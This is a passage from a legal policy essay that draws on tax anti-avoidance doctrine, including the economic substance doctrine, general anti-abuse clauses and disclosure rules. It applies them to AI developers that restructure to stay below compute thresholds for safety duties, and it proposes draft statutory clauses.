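A tax law passed in 2017 seemed to allow this. A US company that sold a foreign one could treat its gain as a dividend, up to the amount of the foreign company's earnings, and deduct that dividend. Congress intended the deduction for earnings it had exempted from a new tax on foreign profits. But a US owner owed the new tax only if it still owned the foreign company on the last day of that company's tax year. Earnings that arose shortly before a December sale would therefore escape the tax but still count toward the deduction.

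Telenet did not have enough earnings, so Liberty Global's advisers designed a way to create them. The plan, codenamed Project Soy, went through sixteen versions. The Tenth Circuit's *Liberty Global, Inc. v. United States* (2026) describes the final one, which took four days in December 2018:

1. Telenet's operating company wrote down the recorded value of its shares by $4.6 billion and came to owe money to its own holding company.
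2. The holding company took direct ownership of a financing company, for $4.
3. The operating company changed its legal form, so that US tax law began to treat it as separate from the holding company. This turned debts and claims inside the group into about $4.8 billion of earnings on paper.
4. A Liberty Global subsidiary sold the stake to the British parent.

The Treasury closed the gap in 2019 with a rule that applied retroactively to 2018. Liberty Global first filed a return that followed the rule, then amended the return and sued for a refund of nearly $110 million. A judge struck down the rule because the Treasury had issued it without public consultation, so the government relied on the economic substance doctrine instead.

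Liberty Global admitted that the first three steps had not meaningfully changed its economic position and had served no substantial non-tax purpose. It also admitted that it would probably not have taken them without the fourth. It argued only that the doctrine was not relevant.

In April 2026 the Tenth Circuit rejected that argument by two votes to one. Judge Murphy wrote that the doctrine is relevant when a taxpayer uses the code mechanically to get a benefit that Congress did not intend. He called the dispute over whether relevance is a separate question "a red herring" here, because the plan fit that description. Congress can grant a benefit to a transaction that has no economic substance, as it did with the export companies in *Summa Holdings*, but there was no sign that it had done so for this plan.

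Liberty Global also argued that its steps were ordinary, such as forming a corporation. According to the law firm Proskauer, congressional tax staff said in 2010 that the doctrine was not relevant to certain "basic business transactions", such as choosing between debt and equity. The majority judged the plan as a whole and held that including a basic step did not protect it. If it did, advisers would soon add one to every scheme.

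Judge Eid, dissenting, would apply the doctrine only when the wording of a tax provision refers to economic reality or motive, as "loss", "indebtedness" and "reorganization" do. The rules that let a business choose its tax classification contain no such wording, so a taxpayer may choose a classification purely to save tax. In her view the majority gave the government a "blank check" to attack any transaction it disliked.

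Liberty Global asked the full court to rehear the case, with support from business groups (Crowell & Moring, *Amici Rally Behind Liberty Global*). On 17 August 2026 the Tenth Circuit refused, with three of its twelve judges voting to rehear. The Tax Court has followed its own approach. In May it upheld a 40% penalty against Curtis Kadau, another business owner with a small insurance company (Bloomberg Tax, *Microcaptive Case Warrants Harsher Tax Penalties, Court Says*, 2026). That case did not test the limits of relevance, because Kadau conceded the point. The Patels have appealed to the Fifth Circuit (Lucero, *Eye Doctor Appeals Microcaptive Tax Payments At 5th Circ*, 2026).

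Legislators should not draw broad conclusions from these government victories. Liberty Global had admitted that its plan was empty, and Patel's own emails were damning. Neither case shows how a court would treat a plan that, like Parent's, had a real business reason and also reduced legal duties.

### The two prongs as a test for AI duties

If an AI law copied section 7701(o) word for word, Parent would pass the first prong. Its economic position has plainly changed, because outside investors now own 55% of TrainCo and will take that share of its profits. But a change in who receives the profits does nothing to prevent an accident. The test in an AI law should instead be whether the restructuring meaningfully changed who decides on training, release and safeguards. The second prong needs less adjustment. It would require the restructuring to have a substantial purpose other than lighter duties.

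Parent appoints most of TrainCo's board and owns all of TuneCo, so Parent's managers can still decide what both companies train and when they stop. Parent also decides when to launch the product, and it can overrule TuneCo on safeguards. The restructuring fails the first prong because it gave the engineers who do most of the training a new employer without giving anyone else the power to stop a dangerous release.

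It passes the second prong, because TrainCo needs the $200 million to train models. The plan as a whole therefore fails a test that requires both prongs but passes a test that requires only one. The table compares the plan with four other things Parent might do.

| What Parent does | Do new people decide? | Substantial purpose besides lighter duties? | Both prongs required | Either prong enough |
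|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forms TrainCo with $200 million from investors | No | Yes | Fails | Survives |
| Forms TrainCo with its own money, only to split the training | No | No | Fails | Fails |
| Sells its whole model business to an unrelated company for a good price | Yes | Yes | Survives | Survives |
| Gives that business to an independent foundation, only to be rid of the duties | Yes | No | Fails | Survives |
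| Trains a smaller model, only to be rid of the duties | No | No | Fails | Fails |

If firms could pass the test by satisfying either the effect prong or the purpose prong, it would catch little avoidance. Almost any restructuring raises money, attracts staff, limits liability or simplifies the accounts, and a firm could pass by pointing to one such benefit of some size. This is a good reason to require firms to satisfy both prongs.

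However, requiring both prongs works poorly in the foundation example. When a court disregards a tax transaction, the taxpayer owes money and can usually pay it. If a regulator disregarded the gift to the foundation, Parent would owe safety duties for a model it could no longer test, correct or withdraw. A safety law should let duties move with control, whatever the motive, but only if the new holder accepts them and can perform them, which would rule out a foundation with no engineers.

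The result for TrainCo also depends on how much of the plan the regulator tests at once. In *Liberty Global* the courts considered all four steps when deciding that the doctrine was relevant, but they disregarded only the first three. The sale to the British parent stood, and its gain became taxable. A regulator could likewise accept TrainCo and its investors but disregard the split in the training. The $200 million explains why TrainCo exists but not why the group split the training. Unless Parent had a technical reason for the split, that step would fail both prongs, so it would fail even a test that requires only one.

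### Lighter duties that the law wants

The last row of the table is a serious problem. If Parent trains a smaller model only to reduce its obligations, both prongs count against it, because the same people still decide everything and Parent has no other purpose. Yet a less capable model usually poses less danger. Legislators who set a threshold at 10^26 FLOP meant developers below it to have lighter duties, so the law would penalize a response it was designed to encourage.

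Tax law has the same difficulty, since Congress often uses tax relief to change what people do. In a 1995 case about tax credits for solar water heaters, the Ninth Circuit warned that a government that demands a profit before tax "takes away with the executive hand what it gives with the legislative". Wood LLP's *The Codified Economic Substance Doctrine* notes that the congressional staff who explained section 7701(o) did not expect it to deny benefits that fit Congress's purpose. The Patels made this argument, saying that Congress had encouraged small insurers. The Tax Court replied that Congress had not encouraged anyone to deduct premiums for arrangements that were not insurance.

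The best answer is therefore to decide relevance first, as the Tax Court does. An AI law has no ninety years of cases to help a judge with that decision, and the rival tax tests would give different results. On Judge Eid's approach, a regulator could challenge Parent's claim that it did not train a model, because "train" describes a real activity. It probably couldn't challenge a developer that let a retailer put its name on the product, because a name is only a form. On the majority's approach it could challenge both, provided it could show what the legislature intended. Drafters can reduce the argument by writing the intention into the statute:

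A restructuring lightens a duty only if it meaningfully changes who can decide on the training, release or safeguards of the model or system, and has a substantial purpose other than lightening duties. This test does not apply if the duty is lighter because the firm has made its model or system less capable of the harm the duty addresses, stopped a regulated use, or transferred the business to an unaffiliated firm that takes on the duty and can perform it.

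If Parent dropped TuneCo's training and sold TrainCo's base model, the product would take 24% less compute (0.8×10^26 FLOP instead of 1.05×10^26). Parent could then probably rely on the exception, but it could not rely on it for its actual product, which took as much compute as the model it used to sell.

The exception refers to capability because compute can be a misleading measure of danger. A lab that distilled a large model into a small one would fall below the compute threshold without necessarily making the product less dangerous. The clause would require the lab to show with test results that the small model was less capable of causing the harms in question. The drawback is that honest developers of small models might also feel obliged to run expensive tests. The clause limits this burden by covering only restructurings, which the statute should define as changes in a firm's corporate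 structure, contracts or division of work. A start-up that had only ever built small models would not have to provide test results.

Critics of the tax doctrine also object that firms cannot know in advance whether it applies. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance (2026), which campaigns for lower taxes, made this point in a brief to the Tax Court in *Harty v. Commissioner*, a case about instalment sales that was still pending in August. It argues that people need fair notice of what the law forbids, especially since good faith is no defence to the penalty. The objection is stronger for AI law because the statutes are new. But the IRS added to the uncertainty in tax law by announcing in 2010 that it would not rule on whether the doctrine is relevant to a transaction, as Proskauer notes. An AI regulator could issue such rulings. It would receive few requests because few companies train frontier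 models, and Parent could ask about TrainCo before the investors paid.

### Safety has no common measure

In a tax case, a court can compare a deal's expected profit with the tax saved, both in dollars, and see when the profit is too small to matter. Safety has no such unit, so nobody can calculate how much less safe a model becomes when its developer splits the training between two companies. A regulator may therefore struggle to show whether a change of control was meaningful.

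However, the first prong depends on who holds three powers, which a regulator can find out from board rules, contracts and computer access without measuring safety. Tax judges often work in a similar way. In *Patel*, the court observed that the money had gone round in a circle and that Patel still controlled his insurers, apart from interests he had passed to his children. It did not compute a ratio. Merger authorities also have no unit for measuring control, but they still decide whether one company controls another.

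Partial changes in control are harder to assess. Suppose TrainCo's investors obtain a veto over the release of its base model. Parent can no longer release it alone, but the investors cannot order a release either. A workable test would be whether Parent can still train, release and alter the model over everyone else's objection. If it can, nothing meaningful has changed. If it needs the investors' consent, they share the decision, and the statute could make them share the attached duties. Investors might then refuse the veto to avoid those duties, which would leave Parent in sole control and fully responsible.

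Comparing dollar amounts can still help with the second prong, but the $200 million Parent received overstates its financial motive, because Parent gave up 55% of TrainCo in exchange. The benefit of the structure is only what Parent gained over its next-best source of funds. If a loan would have cost Parent $3 million a year more, that benefit is $9 million over three years, half the $18 million that the duties would have cost the group.

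### Purposes written after the decision

A firm that restructures to escape its obligations can easily document a legitimate reason for the change. Patel's lawyer wrote a business plan explaining why an insurance company made commercial sense, but the Tax Court found that he had written it to justify a decision already made. Advisers have drawn the lesson that firms should document their reasons earlier. Preng and colleagues recommend recording a genuine non-tax purpose at the time of the transaction, and Proskauer gives similar advice. An AI company's lawyers would do the same, and its minutes would record funding, specialisation and recruitment as reasons long before anyone mentioned a compute threshold.

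A regulator can check a firm's stated reason for restructuring against what the firm did. Patel said he distrusted commercial insurers and had set up his own insurance company partly because of a malpractice incident, yet he kept his malpractice cover with a commercial insurer. He never checked whether other insurers offered the same policies for less. In December 2012, his assistant emailed to ask for the most the businesses could pay in. The judges could see from this request that he was not shopping for insurance.

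It also helps to ask whether the restructuring produced the promised benefit. The Senate Finance Committee's *Economic Substance Doctrine* notes that some courts refused tax benefits because the structure had not produced the business benefit claimed for it. Parent's claim about funding would hold up well, since the investors did pay. A claim that TrainCo was meant to become a specialist supplier of base models would be weak if TuneCo were still TrainCo's only customer two years later. Patel's companies were in much the same position, because he founded them and was their only source of business.

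Even with these checks, a firm with a real secondary reason for restructuring will often pass the second prong, however much it also wanted to escape its duties. Before 2010 at least, a taxpayer who wanted both a tax saving and a profit could satisfy the purpose test, and a "substantial" purpose need not be the main one. This matters less if the law requires a restructuring to pass both prongs, because a good reason for forming TrainCo does not take any decision away from Parent.

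Parent could also try to disguise its control. TrainCo's directors might hold their own meetings and record their own votes, but approve whatever Parent wanted. The regulator should look at conduct, as it would with purpose. It could find out who drafted the training plan, whether TrainCo was free to license the model to Parent's competitors, and whether its directors had ever refused Parent anything. A short record without refusals would prove little, since partners often agree. But if the engineers had objected to a release and the directors had approved it at Parent's request without discussion, the regulator would have strong evidence that Parent was still making the decision.

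## Choosing between specific rules and a general anti-avoidance clause

A parent company's lawyers will look for gaps in a new statute. If it adds up affiliates' compute, they will look for a partner that isn't an affiliate. If it treats steps taken within two years as one transaction, they will wait until the two years have passed. Legislators can respond to each move with another specific rule, or they can write a general anti-avoidance clause, which lets an authority or court set aside any arrangement made to defeat the purpose of the law.

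### What rules and standards cost

A town's fire law could set a rule that any restaurant with more than 50 seats must have a second exit, or a standard that every restaurant must have enough exits for everyone to leave safely. The rule is easier to follow because the owner only has to count seats, while the standard may require paying an adviser and still leave the owner unsure whether the inspector will agree. But under the standard, an owner gains nothing by dividing a 60-seat room between two companies, because the same 60 people still have to get out.

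In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) distinguishes rules, whose meaning legislators decide before anyone acts, from standards, whose meaning officials and judges decide afterwards. Rules usually cost more to write because someone has to study the problem first. Standards usually cost more to apply because each firm has to work out what the law requires and each judge has to decide the question from scratch.

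The better choice therefore depends on how often the question comes up. Suppose that a precise rule costs $5 million to prepare and $10,000 for each firm to apply, while a standard costs $1 million to prepare and $200,000 to apply. (These figures are invented.) The two cost the same when the number of firms is

($5 million − $1 million) ÷ ($200,000 − $10,000) ≈ 21.

A general standard, such as an anti-avoidance clause, is cheaper than specific rules when it covers few firms, but not when it covers many. Few companies train models with 10^26 FLOP, so a standard may suit them. Thousands of employers will buy AI recruitment tools, and they need rules they can follow without a lawyer.

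Kaplow also separates the choice between rules and standards from the choice between simple and detailed law. California's threshold of 10^26 operations misses small, dangerous models because it is simple. A longer rule could cover distillation, model reuse and other cases, but it would take more work to write and read. People also follow a law more closely when they can easily find out what it requires, which is an argument against standards where the firms are small.

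### How a general clause keeps the rules short

David Weisbach, a tax scholar at the University of Chicago, explained in *Formalism in the Tax Law* (1999) why tax rules rarely stay simple. Any simple rule gives the wrong answer in a few unusual cases. In most fields this does little harm, because the cases stay unusual. In tax, advisers look for the cases where the rule is wrong in their clients' favour and sell them widely. Legislators then add a second rule, and advisers look for its mistakes too. Weisbach argued that a broad anti-abuse standard can break this cycle, because legislators can leave a simple rule alone if officials can challenge deals that exploit its mistakes.

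The European Commission's new guidance on marking AI-generated content is a good test of this choice. Providers need not mark very short texts, which Slaughter and May reports means 200 tokens or fewer. The limit is easy to apply and spares providers from marking one-line replies. But a provider might deliver a 1,000-token article as five unmarked pieces. The Commission could add a rule about consecutive pieces, then another about pieces sent a minute apart. With a general anti-avoidance clause, it could instead keep the limit and challenge the few providers that abuse it.

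A general anti-avoidance clause makes the simple rule less certain, because a firm that has counted its tokens correctly may still have to explain itself. A purpose test limits this burden for most firms, since a firm that sends short messages because customers like them is not avoiding the rule.

### The British, Canadian and EU clauses

According to HMRC (2018), the British tax authority, the UK's general anti-abuse rule goes back to a 2011 report by a study group under the barrister Graham Aaronson, which recommended a narrow rule against abusive schemes. The UK rule, in Part 5 of the Finance Act 2013, applies if a tax advantage was a main purpose of an arrangement and the arrangement was abusive. An arrangement is abusive if entering into it or carrying it out "cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action" under the tax provisions concerned.

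ICAS's *Dirty dozen*, an update for Scottish chartered accountants, calls this the "double reasonableness" test. Even if a judge finds a scheme unreasonable, the taxpayer still wins if a reasonable person could have considered it reasonable, so the clause covers only schemes that hardly anyone would defend.

Canada has had a general anti-avoidance clause, section 245 of its Income Tax Act, since 1988. It denies a tax benefit if a transaction had an avoidance purpose and misused or abused the provisions that gave the benefit. The government has to show what those provisions were for, and two Supreme Court cases illustrate how much the outcome can depend on this.

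In *Canada v. Alta Energy Luxembourg* (2021), American investors had moved their shares in a Canadian company to a new Luxembourg company, which then sold them at a gain of more than C$380 million. A tax treaty exempted the gain. The majority found nothing in the treaty showing that it was meant to exclude companies with so few links to Luxembourg, so the investors kept the exemption.

The taxpayer in *Deans Knight Income Corp. v. Canada* (2023) was a failing drug company with about C$90 million in unused losses and other deductions. It would have forfeited them if someone acquired control of it, meaning a majority of the votes. An investor, Matco, took less than a majority, but an agreement let it choose the directors and restricted what the company could do without its consent. The company then raised money for an entirely new business and used the old losses to offset its profits. A majority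 of the court ruled against the company, holding that Matco had gained the functional equivalent of control, which defeated the purpose of the rule. Parent's position in TrainCo is much the same, since it owns 45% and appoints most of the board.

Canada strengthened section 245 for transactions from 2024 onward. Avoidance now need only be one of a transaction's main purposes, whereas before it had to be the primary purpose. A significant lack of economic substance now tends to show abuse. Parliament also added a penalty of 25% of the tax benefit.

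Since 2019, Article 6 of the EU's Anti-Tax Avoidance Directive has required member states, when calculating company taxes, to ignore arrangements that are "not genuine" and whose main purposes include gaining a tax advantage that defeats the object of the law. An arrangement is not genuine to the extent that it lacks valid commercial reasons reflecting economic reality.

The table supposes that each clause covered AI duties instead of taxes.

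| Clause | Test besides purpose | Who has to prove it | Parent's split training |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | No reasonable person could think the arrangement reasonable | The tax authority | Probably survives if independent engineers would defend the split |
| Canada | Misuse or abuse of the provisions | The government proves abuse, but the taxpayer must rebut the claim of an avoidance purpose | Probably fails, if the statute shows that the duties should follow control |
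| EU | Not genuine | National law decides | The split fails without a commercial reason, while TrainCo itself survives |

The words "to the extent" in the EU clause are useful to a drafter because they let an authority disregard the split without disregarding the $200 million investment.

### What these clauses did to avoidance and investment

*The General Anti-Avoidance Rule* (Cowx and Kerr, 2024) compared companies in countries that introduced or strengthened a general anti-avoidance clause with companies in countries that had not. Tax avoidance fell significantly after the change, most of all among companies that had previously avoided the most tax and in countries where the taxpayer bears the burden of proof. The finding on burden of proof may be the most useful one for an AI regulator, because the regulator will know much less about a training run than the developer does.

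*The effect of the general anti-avoidance rule on corporate tax avoidance* (Leung, Richardson and Taylor, 2019) also found less avoidance among 517 Chinese firms after China introduced its clause in 2008. This is weaker evidence for the clause itself, because China consolidated and tightened its tax legislation at the same time, and the researchers attribute the fall to those changes.

In tax law, general clauses also seem to reduce foreign investment. *Anti-tax avoidance rules and the real effects on foreign direct investment*, by Cowx and Kerr, examines 12 occasions between 2010 and 2019 on which an OECD or G20 country adopted or significantly changed such a clause. It compares the growth of foreign investment in those countries, for two years on either side of each change, with growth in countries that had not made a similar change. Growth fell by 9.7 to 11.6 percentage points relative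 to the comparison countries. A country whose foreign investment would have grown by 12% in a year would have seen growth of only 0.4% to 2.3%. The result held when money that merely passes through shell companies was excluded. The period studied is too short to show whether growth later recovered.

Specific rules also reduce investment. Cowx and Kerr found that rules on the prices companies charge their own affiliates cut investment growth by 11.0 to 13.1 points, at least as much as the general clauses did. In *At A Cost*, De Mooij and Liu (2018) studied similar pricing rules in 27 countries. Affiliates of multinationals invested over 11% less after the rules were introduced, but their groups' total investment did not fall significantly, which suggests that the groups moved projects to other countries.

 

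An AI clause would probably have a smaller effect. A tax takes a share of every project's profit, while the duties in the example cost Parent's group $6 million a year, about 1% of its $620 million revenue. Moving abroad also achieves less when duties depend on where the product is sold. A lab that leaves the EU is still subject to the AI Act's duties if it sells there.

### Abuse of rights in EU law

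EU courts already have a general principle against avoidance, which they developed without a clause. In 1987 a German company, Emsland-Stärke, exported starch products to Switzerland and claimed EU export refunds. The goods cleared Swiss customs and went straight back to Germany. The company had met every formal condition for the refund. In its judgment of 2000, the Court of Justice held that it could still lose the money if two things were true:

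- objectively, the purpose of the rules had not been achieved, even though the company had formally observed them;
- subjectively, the company had intended to gain an advantage by creating the conditions for it artificially.

*Halifax* (2006) extended the ban on abusive practices to value added tax (VAT). The bank wanted to build call centres but could normally recover less than 5% of the VAT on them, because most banking is exempt. It passed the building work through other companies in its group so that they could recover all the VAT. The Court ruled that such a scheme is abusive if it produces a tax advantage contrary to the purpose of the rules and objective factors show that this advantage was its essential aim. The authorities may then redefine the transactions as they would have been without the abuse.

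The EU principle prohibiting abusive practices could probably reach some avoidance of the AI Act. In *Cussens* (2017) the Court said that authorities could apply it directly to VAT even where national law contained no such provision. It fits best where a firm claims a benefit. Under the Act's transitional rule, one early sale can exempt a whole type of high-risk system from the new requirements. If a provider sold a single unit to its own subsidiary just before the deadline, it would create the condition for the benefit artificially, much as Emsland-Stärke did, and the sale would not serve the rule's purpose of protecting products already in use.

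It fits less well where a firm falls outside a definition. A developer that lets a retailer put its name on a system isn't claiming any right under the Act, and may never have contact with the regulator. It is also harder to apply to firms with genuine business activity. In *Cadbury Schweppes* (2006) the Court ruled that governments could use certain anti-avoidance taxes against subsidiaries elsewhere in the EU only if the arrangements were wholly artificial. A company like TrainCo, with its own engineers and investors, would rely on that case.

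The abuse of rights principle doesn't support fines. The Court said in *Emsland-Stärke* and *Halifax* that repaying an undue advantage is not a penalty, and that a penalty would need a clear and unambiguous legal basis. The Commission might therefore use the principle to place a duty on a firm, but would struggle to fine the firm for the months before that.

### The Digital Markets Act's ban on splitting services

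Article 13 of the Digital Markets Act, a 2022 EU law on large online platforms, falls between a specific rule and a general clause. The Act puts extra duties on companies it calls gatekeepers. It presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if the company is large enough and its service has, among other things, at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

Article 13 of the EU's Digital Markets Act forbids a company that provides platform services to divide them, by contractual, commercial, technical or any other means, to avoid the numerical thresholds. For example, a company could not avoid them by splitting a messaging app with 60 million users into two apps with 30 million each. If a company tries this, the Commission can still designate it as a gatekeeper, and it can demand information as soon as it suspects a split. A gatekeeper also may not undermine its obligations through any behaviour,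 including interface design.

The wording gives firms fair warning because it names the forbidden act, and it is hard to plan around because the list of means is open. A similar provision in an AI law could read:

> No person may divide the training, development or supply of a model or system, by any means, in order to stay below a threshold in this Act.

This would cover the split between TrainCo and TuneCo, but not rebranding, a narrowed statement of purpose or the single unit sold before a deadline, because none of them involves a split. The regulator would also need a remedy like the Commission's power to designate, which California's regulators lack.

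### Fair notice when fines are heavy

A company that risks a fine of 7% of its worldwide revenue should be able to find out beforehand what the law forbids. In May 2004 Poland's Constitutional Tribunal struck down the country's first general tax anti-avoidance clause, little more than a year after it took effect, partly because taxpayers could not predict how officials would use it. Poland has had a new clause since 2016.

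The Court of Justice's distinction between repayment and penalty suggests a way to meet the objection. The clause can restore the duty from the day the regulator gives notice and allow fines only if the firm then fails to perform it, so that no firm is fined for misreading a vague standard.

The weakness of this design is that a firm keeps whatever it saved before the notice. Parent's group would be no better off if the notice came within the first year, but $8 million ahead if it came after three years. A regulator that learns of restructurings late would need a way to recover the gain, at least from firms that concealed them.

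Canada lets taxpayers avoid its 25% penalty if they disclosed the transaction, or if they reasonably relied on published guidance or a court decision about an almost identical transaction. Past decisions can also give taxpayers notice. *Corporate Shams*, a study in the New York University Law Review, argues that more than a century of court opinions on corporate tax abuse collectively shows where legal planning turns into abuse. An AI regulator will have no such record at first, which is a good reason to publish every decision it makes under the clause.

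### Judges who hold to the text

Some judges, like the court in *Summa Holdings*, distrust any doctrine that overrides the words of a statute. *The Substantive Canons of Tax Law* (Choi, 2020) describes how this view has encouraged taxpayers to try questionable deals in the hope that courts will not apply the doctrines. Choi also shows that courts use the doctrines inconsistently. For example, most courts do not apply the economic-substance test to renewable energy credits, because Congress created the credits to attract investors who want only the tax saving.

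Choi proposes treating the doctrines as rebuttable presumptions about what a statute means. A judge would assume that Congress did not intend to reward an empty transaction, but would drop the assumption if the provision's text or purpose indicated otherwise.

When a legislature enacts a general clause, as Congress did for economic substance in section 7701(o), critics can no longer complain that judges invented it. Judges still have to identify the purpose that an arrangement defeats, and in *Alta Energy* the government lost on that point. Drafters can help by writing a purpose beside each main duty, so that a judge who reads only the text would find it there. For California's frontier AI framework, the purpose might be "to ensure that whoever controls a frontier model assesses its catastrophic risks before anyone uses it".

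### Selective use and the expert panel

A regulator with a broad power might use it against an unpopular company and spare a favoured one. The UK guards against this with an advisory panel. *A review of cases that have gone to the GAAR panel*, in the British magazine Tax Adviser, explains that HMRC must generally get the panel's opinion before it uses the clause. Courts must take the opinion into account but need not follow it. Three members hear each case and, according to ICAS, normally answer within 60 days of receiving all the material. The panel also approves HMRC's guidance on the clause.

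Tax Research UK's *The new general anti-abuse rule panel is all from the tax profession* (2013) criticised the panel from the other side, arguing that its members would apply a very select view of what is reasonable. It added that HMRC would hardly dare to proceed if even one member defended a scheme, so each member in effect had a veto.

The published opinions don't suggest that the panel protects every scheme. In GAAR Advisory Panel (2026), published in August, the panel found it unreasonable to pay people in a way that disguised their earnings. In GAAR Advisory Panel (2022), it found that a group of companies had acted reasonably in repaying a loan. But nobody, including the critics, can see the cases that HMRC never referred to the panel.

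The problem would be worse for an AI panel, because many of the people who understand large training runs work for the companies that do them. A legislator could reserve a majority of seats for people from universities, security agencies and standards bodies, and bar anyone with a recent financial interest in a developer. The panel should also publish dissents, so that one member's doubts do not end a case unnoticed.

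### Start-ups, open-source developers and safe harbours

Small developers can't easily pay for advice on a vague standard. A three-person company might turn down an investment from a large lab because the deal could look like avoidance, and a volunteer might stop publishing models.

Legislators can limit the clause to large groups. They should measure the combined size of everyone involved in the arrangement, or large firms will use small ones as fronts. TrainCo's revenue is only $30 million, but its combined revenue with Parent is $650 million.

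They can also provide safe harbours, which describe conduct that the regulator promises not to challenge. The AI Act offers little of this kind. Slaughter and May point out that firms can sign codes of practice to help demonstrate compliance, but under the codes' own terms, following them is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

A vague safe harbour can do more harm than good. *Do Substance Rules Have Substance?* (Gschossmann and Pfrang, 2026) found this in tax law. After the *Cadbury Schweppes* ruling, eleven EU countries that taxed parent companies on the income of low-tax subsidiaries had to exempt subsidiaries with real economic activity, but nobody defined how much activity was enough. Multinationals based in those countries raised the share of their new companies set up in low-tax countries by 28% compared with similar groups elsewhere.

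The researchers then looked at subsidiaries that first came under such rules, with a similar exemption, after a 2016 EU directive. These subsidiaries spent more on staff but did not invest more in buildings and equipment. Their sister companies in high-tax countries cut staff costs at the same time, which suggests that the groups had mostly moved activity from one company to another.

An AI safe harbour for companies with "real staff" would invite the same response. Parent could move 40 engineers to TrainCo's payroll and go on directing their work. Safe harbours should instead describe facts that are easy to check and that go with a real loss of control. Two might be:

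- publishing a model's weights for anyone to use, if neither the publisher nor an affiliate sells access to the model;
- modifying an unaffiliated developer's model under terms that the developer offers to all its customers.

The first condition would stop a large lab from publishing a model through a foundation while selling a hosted version itself. The second would exclude TuneCo even if Parent sold it, as long as TuneCo had a special deal with TrainCo.

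### A general clause for an AI law

A clause that puts these pieces together might read:

> (1) If a main purpose of an arrangement is to remove, reduce or delay a duty under this Act, and the arrangement defeats the stated purpose of that duty, the regulator may apply the duty despite the arrangement.
>
> (2) The duty then falls on each party that can decide on the training, release or safeguards of the model or system.
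>
> (3) Before applying the duty, the regulator must obtain and publish the opinion of the expert panel. The duty applies from the date of a written notice. No fine is due for earlier conduct unless the parties concealed the arrangement.
>
> (4) This section applies only if, in the previous year, the parties and their affiliates together had revenue above $500 million or spent more than $100 million on computing to train AI models. It does not apply to conduct within a published safe harbour.

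| Words | What they do |
|---|---|
| "a main purpose" | Prevent Parent from escaping because it also wanted to raise money |
| "remove, reduce or delay" | Cover a firm that only postpones a duty, for example by selling one unit before a deadline |
| "defeats the stated purpose" | Protect firms that respond as the legislature hoped, for example by training a less dangerous model |
| "the regulator may" | Prevent firms from using the clause to rewrite their own arrangements |
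| "each party that can decide" | Place the duty on a firm able to perform it, without asking what the group would have done otherwise |
| "from the date of a written notice" | Give fair notice before any fine |
| "unless the parties concealed" | Remove the reward for hiding an arrangement |
| "the parties and their affiliates together" | Stop a large group from acting through a small company |
| "or spent more than $100 million" | Include well-funded labs with little revenue |

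Under this clause, the regulator would first examine the split between TrainCo and TuneCo. Parent would have to give a reason for it other than the threshold; otherwise, the first condition would be met. The split also leaves a model trained with 1.05×10^26 FLOP without a developer, which defeats the purpose of the duties. The duties would fall on Parent, which still makes the decisions for both companies.

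The general anti-avoidance clause would not cover a developer that lets a retailer rebrand its system to reach more customers, because lighter duties were not a main purpose of the deal. Legislators need a specific rule for these cases, such as one that defines the developer as whoever has power over the safeguards, regardless of motive.

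## Detecting avoidance and setting penalties

A regulator cannot challenge an arrangement it never hears about, even with a general anti-avoidance clause. A customer who buys Parent's product sees only Parent's name, the licence between TrainCo and TuneCo is a private contract, and a finished model doesn't show which company ran which part of its training. If the regulator finds out after three years, the group has already gained $8 million.

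Tax authorities once relied mainly on audits, which could come years after an adviser had sold an avoidance scheme to hundreds of clients. Since about 2000, they have also required taxpayers and advisers to report certain schemes.

### How tax authorities made schemes visible

A disclosure rule requires a report when an arrangement has certain features, whether or not the arrangement is lawful. For example, a tax arrangement may have to be reported because the adviser makes clients keep it secret, or refunds the fee if the tax saving fails. Ordinary advice seldom comes on those terms, so the authority wants to see any arrangement that does.

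| Scheme | What triggers a report | Who must report | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| US reportable transactions (since 2000) | The IRS has listed the scheme or is studying it, or the deal involves secrecy, refundable fees or very large losses | The taxpayer, and any adviser who earns more than a set fee from it | Taxpayer: with the tax return. Adviser: within a month after the quarter ends |
| UK Disclosure of Tax Avoidance Schemes (since 2004) | A tax saving is a main benefit and the scheme has a listed feature, such as a premium fee | The promoter, or the user if the promoter is abroad or the user designed the scheme itself | Promoter: within five days of offering it |
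| EU directive known as DAC6 (adopted in 2018) | The arrangement crosses a border and has a listed feature | The adviser or other intermediary, or the taxpayer if there is none | Within 30 days |

One report of a scheme can lead the authority to its other users. American advisers must keep a list of clients and hand it over on request. HMRC gives each reported scheme a number, which users must put on their tax returns. EU governments share their DAC6 reports with one another.

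The US can also penalise a company up to $200,000 for failing to report a scheme on the IRS's list, even if the company's tax position was correct. The time limit for collecting the tax does not run out until a year after the IRS receives the missing information, so a company cannot avoid the tax by hiding the scheme until the deadline passes.

Britain's disclosure rules helped the government change the law quickly, often before an avoidance scheme had spread. They did less to reduce the number of people using schemes. The National Audit Office reported in 2012 that promoters had disclosed more than 100 new schemes in each of the previous four years. Disclosures later fell steeply, but it is unclear whether promoters stopped selling schemes or stopped reporting them. From 2014 HMRC could demand the disputed tax up front from users of disclosed schemes, which gave promoters a new reason to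 argue that their schemes did not need reporting.

American experience also shows the limits of disclosure. In December 2016 the IRS listed a type of deal in which investors bought shares in land and claimed inflated deductions for promising not to develop it. Investors kept claiming billions of dollars in deductions until Congress capped them in 2022. That same year the Tax Court set aside the listing because the IRS had issued it without public consultation. DAC6 is harder to judge because it began during the pandemic and alongside other new tax rules.

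Few companies train frontier models, so an AI regulator could read every report. But a restructuring like Parent's is usually a one-off, so an adviser's client list would reveal less than it does in tax. An AI law should therefore put the main reporting duty on firms rather than their advisers.

### What AI laws already make visible

The AI Act requires reports from some firms that claim lighter duties. If a provider decides that a system on the high-risk list is exempt under Article 6(3), for example because the system performs only a narrow procedural task, the provider must register itself and the system in an EU database before selling it, according to the European Commission's *Article 49*. In 2025 the Commission proposed abolishing this duty, but Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) reports that the proposal failed.

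The July 2026 amendments shortened the entry, however, by deleting the summary of the provider's reasons for claiming an exemption and the list of countries where it sells the system. Under the amended text in the European Commission's *Annex VIII*, the provider must state the system's purpose and which exemption it relies on. The digital rights network EDRi objects in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that the deletions will make it hard for outsiders to track systems across countries. Providers must still document their reasoning and show it to an authority that asks. Under Article 80, an authority can fine a provider that misclassified a system in order to circumvent the high-risk requirements.

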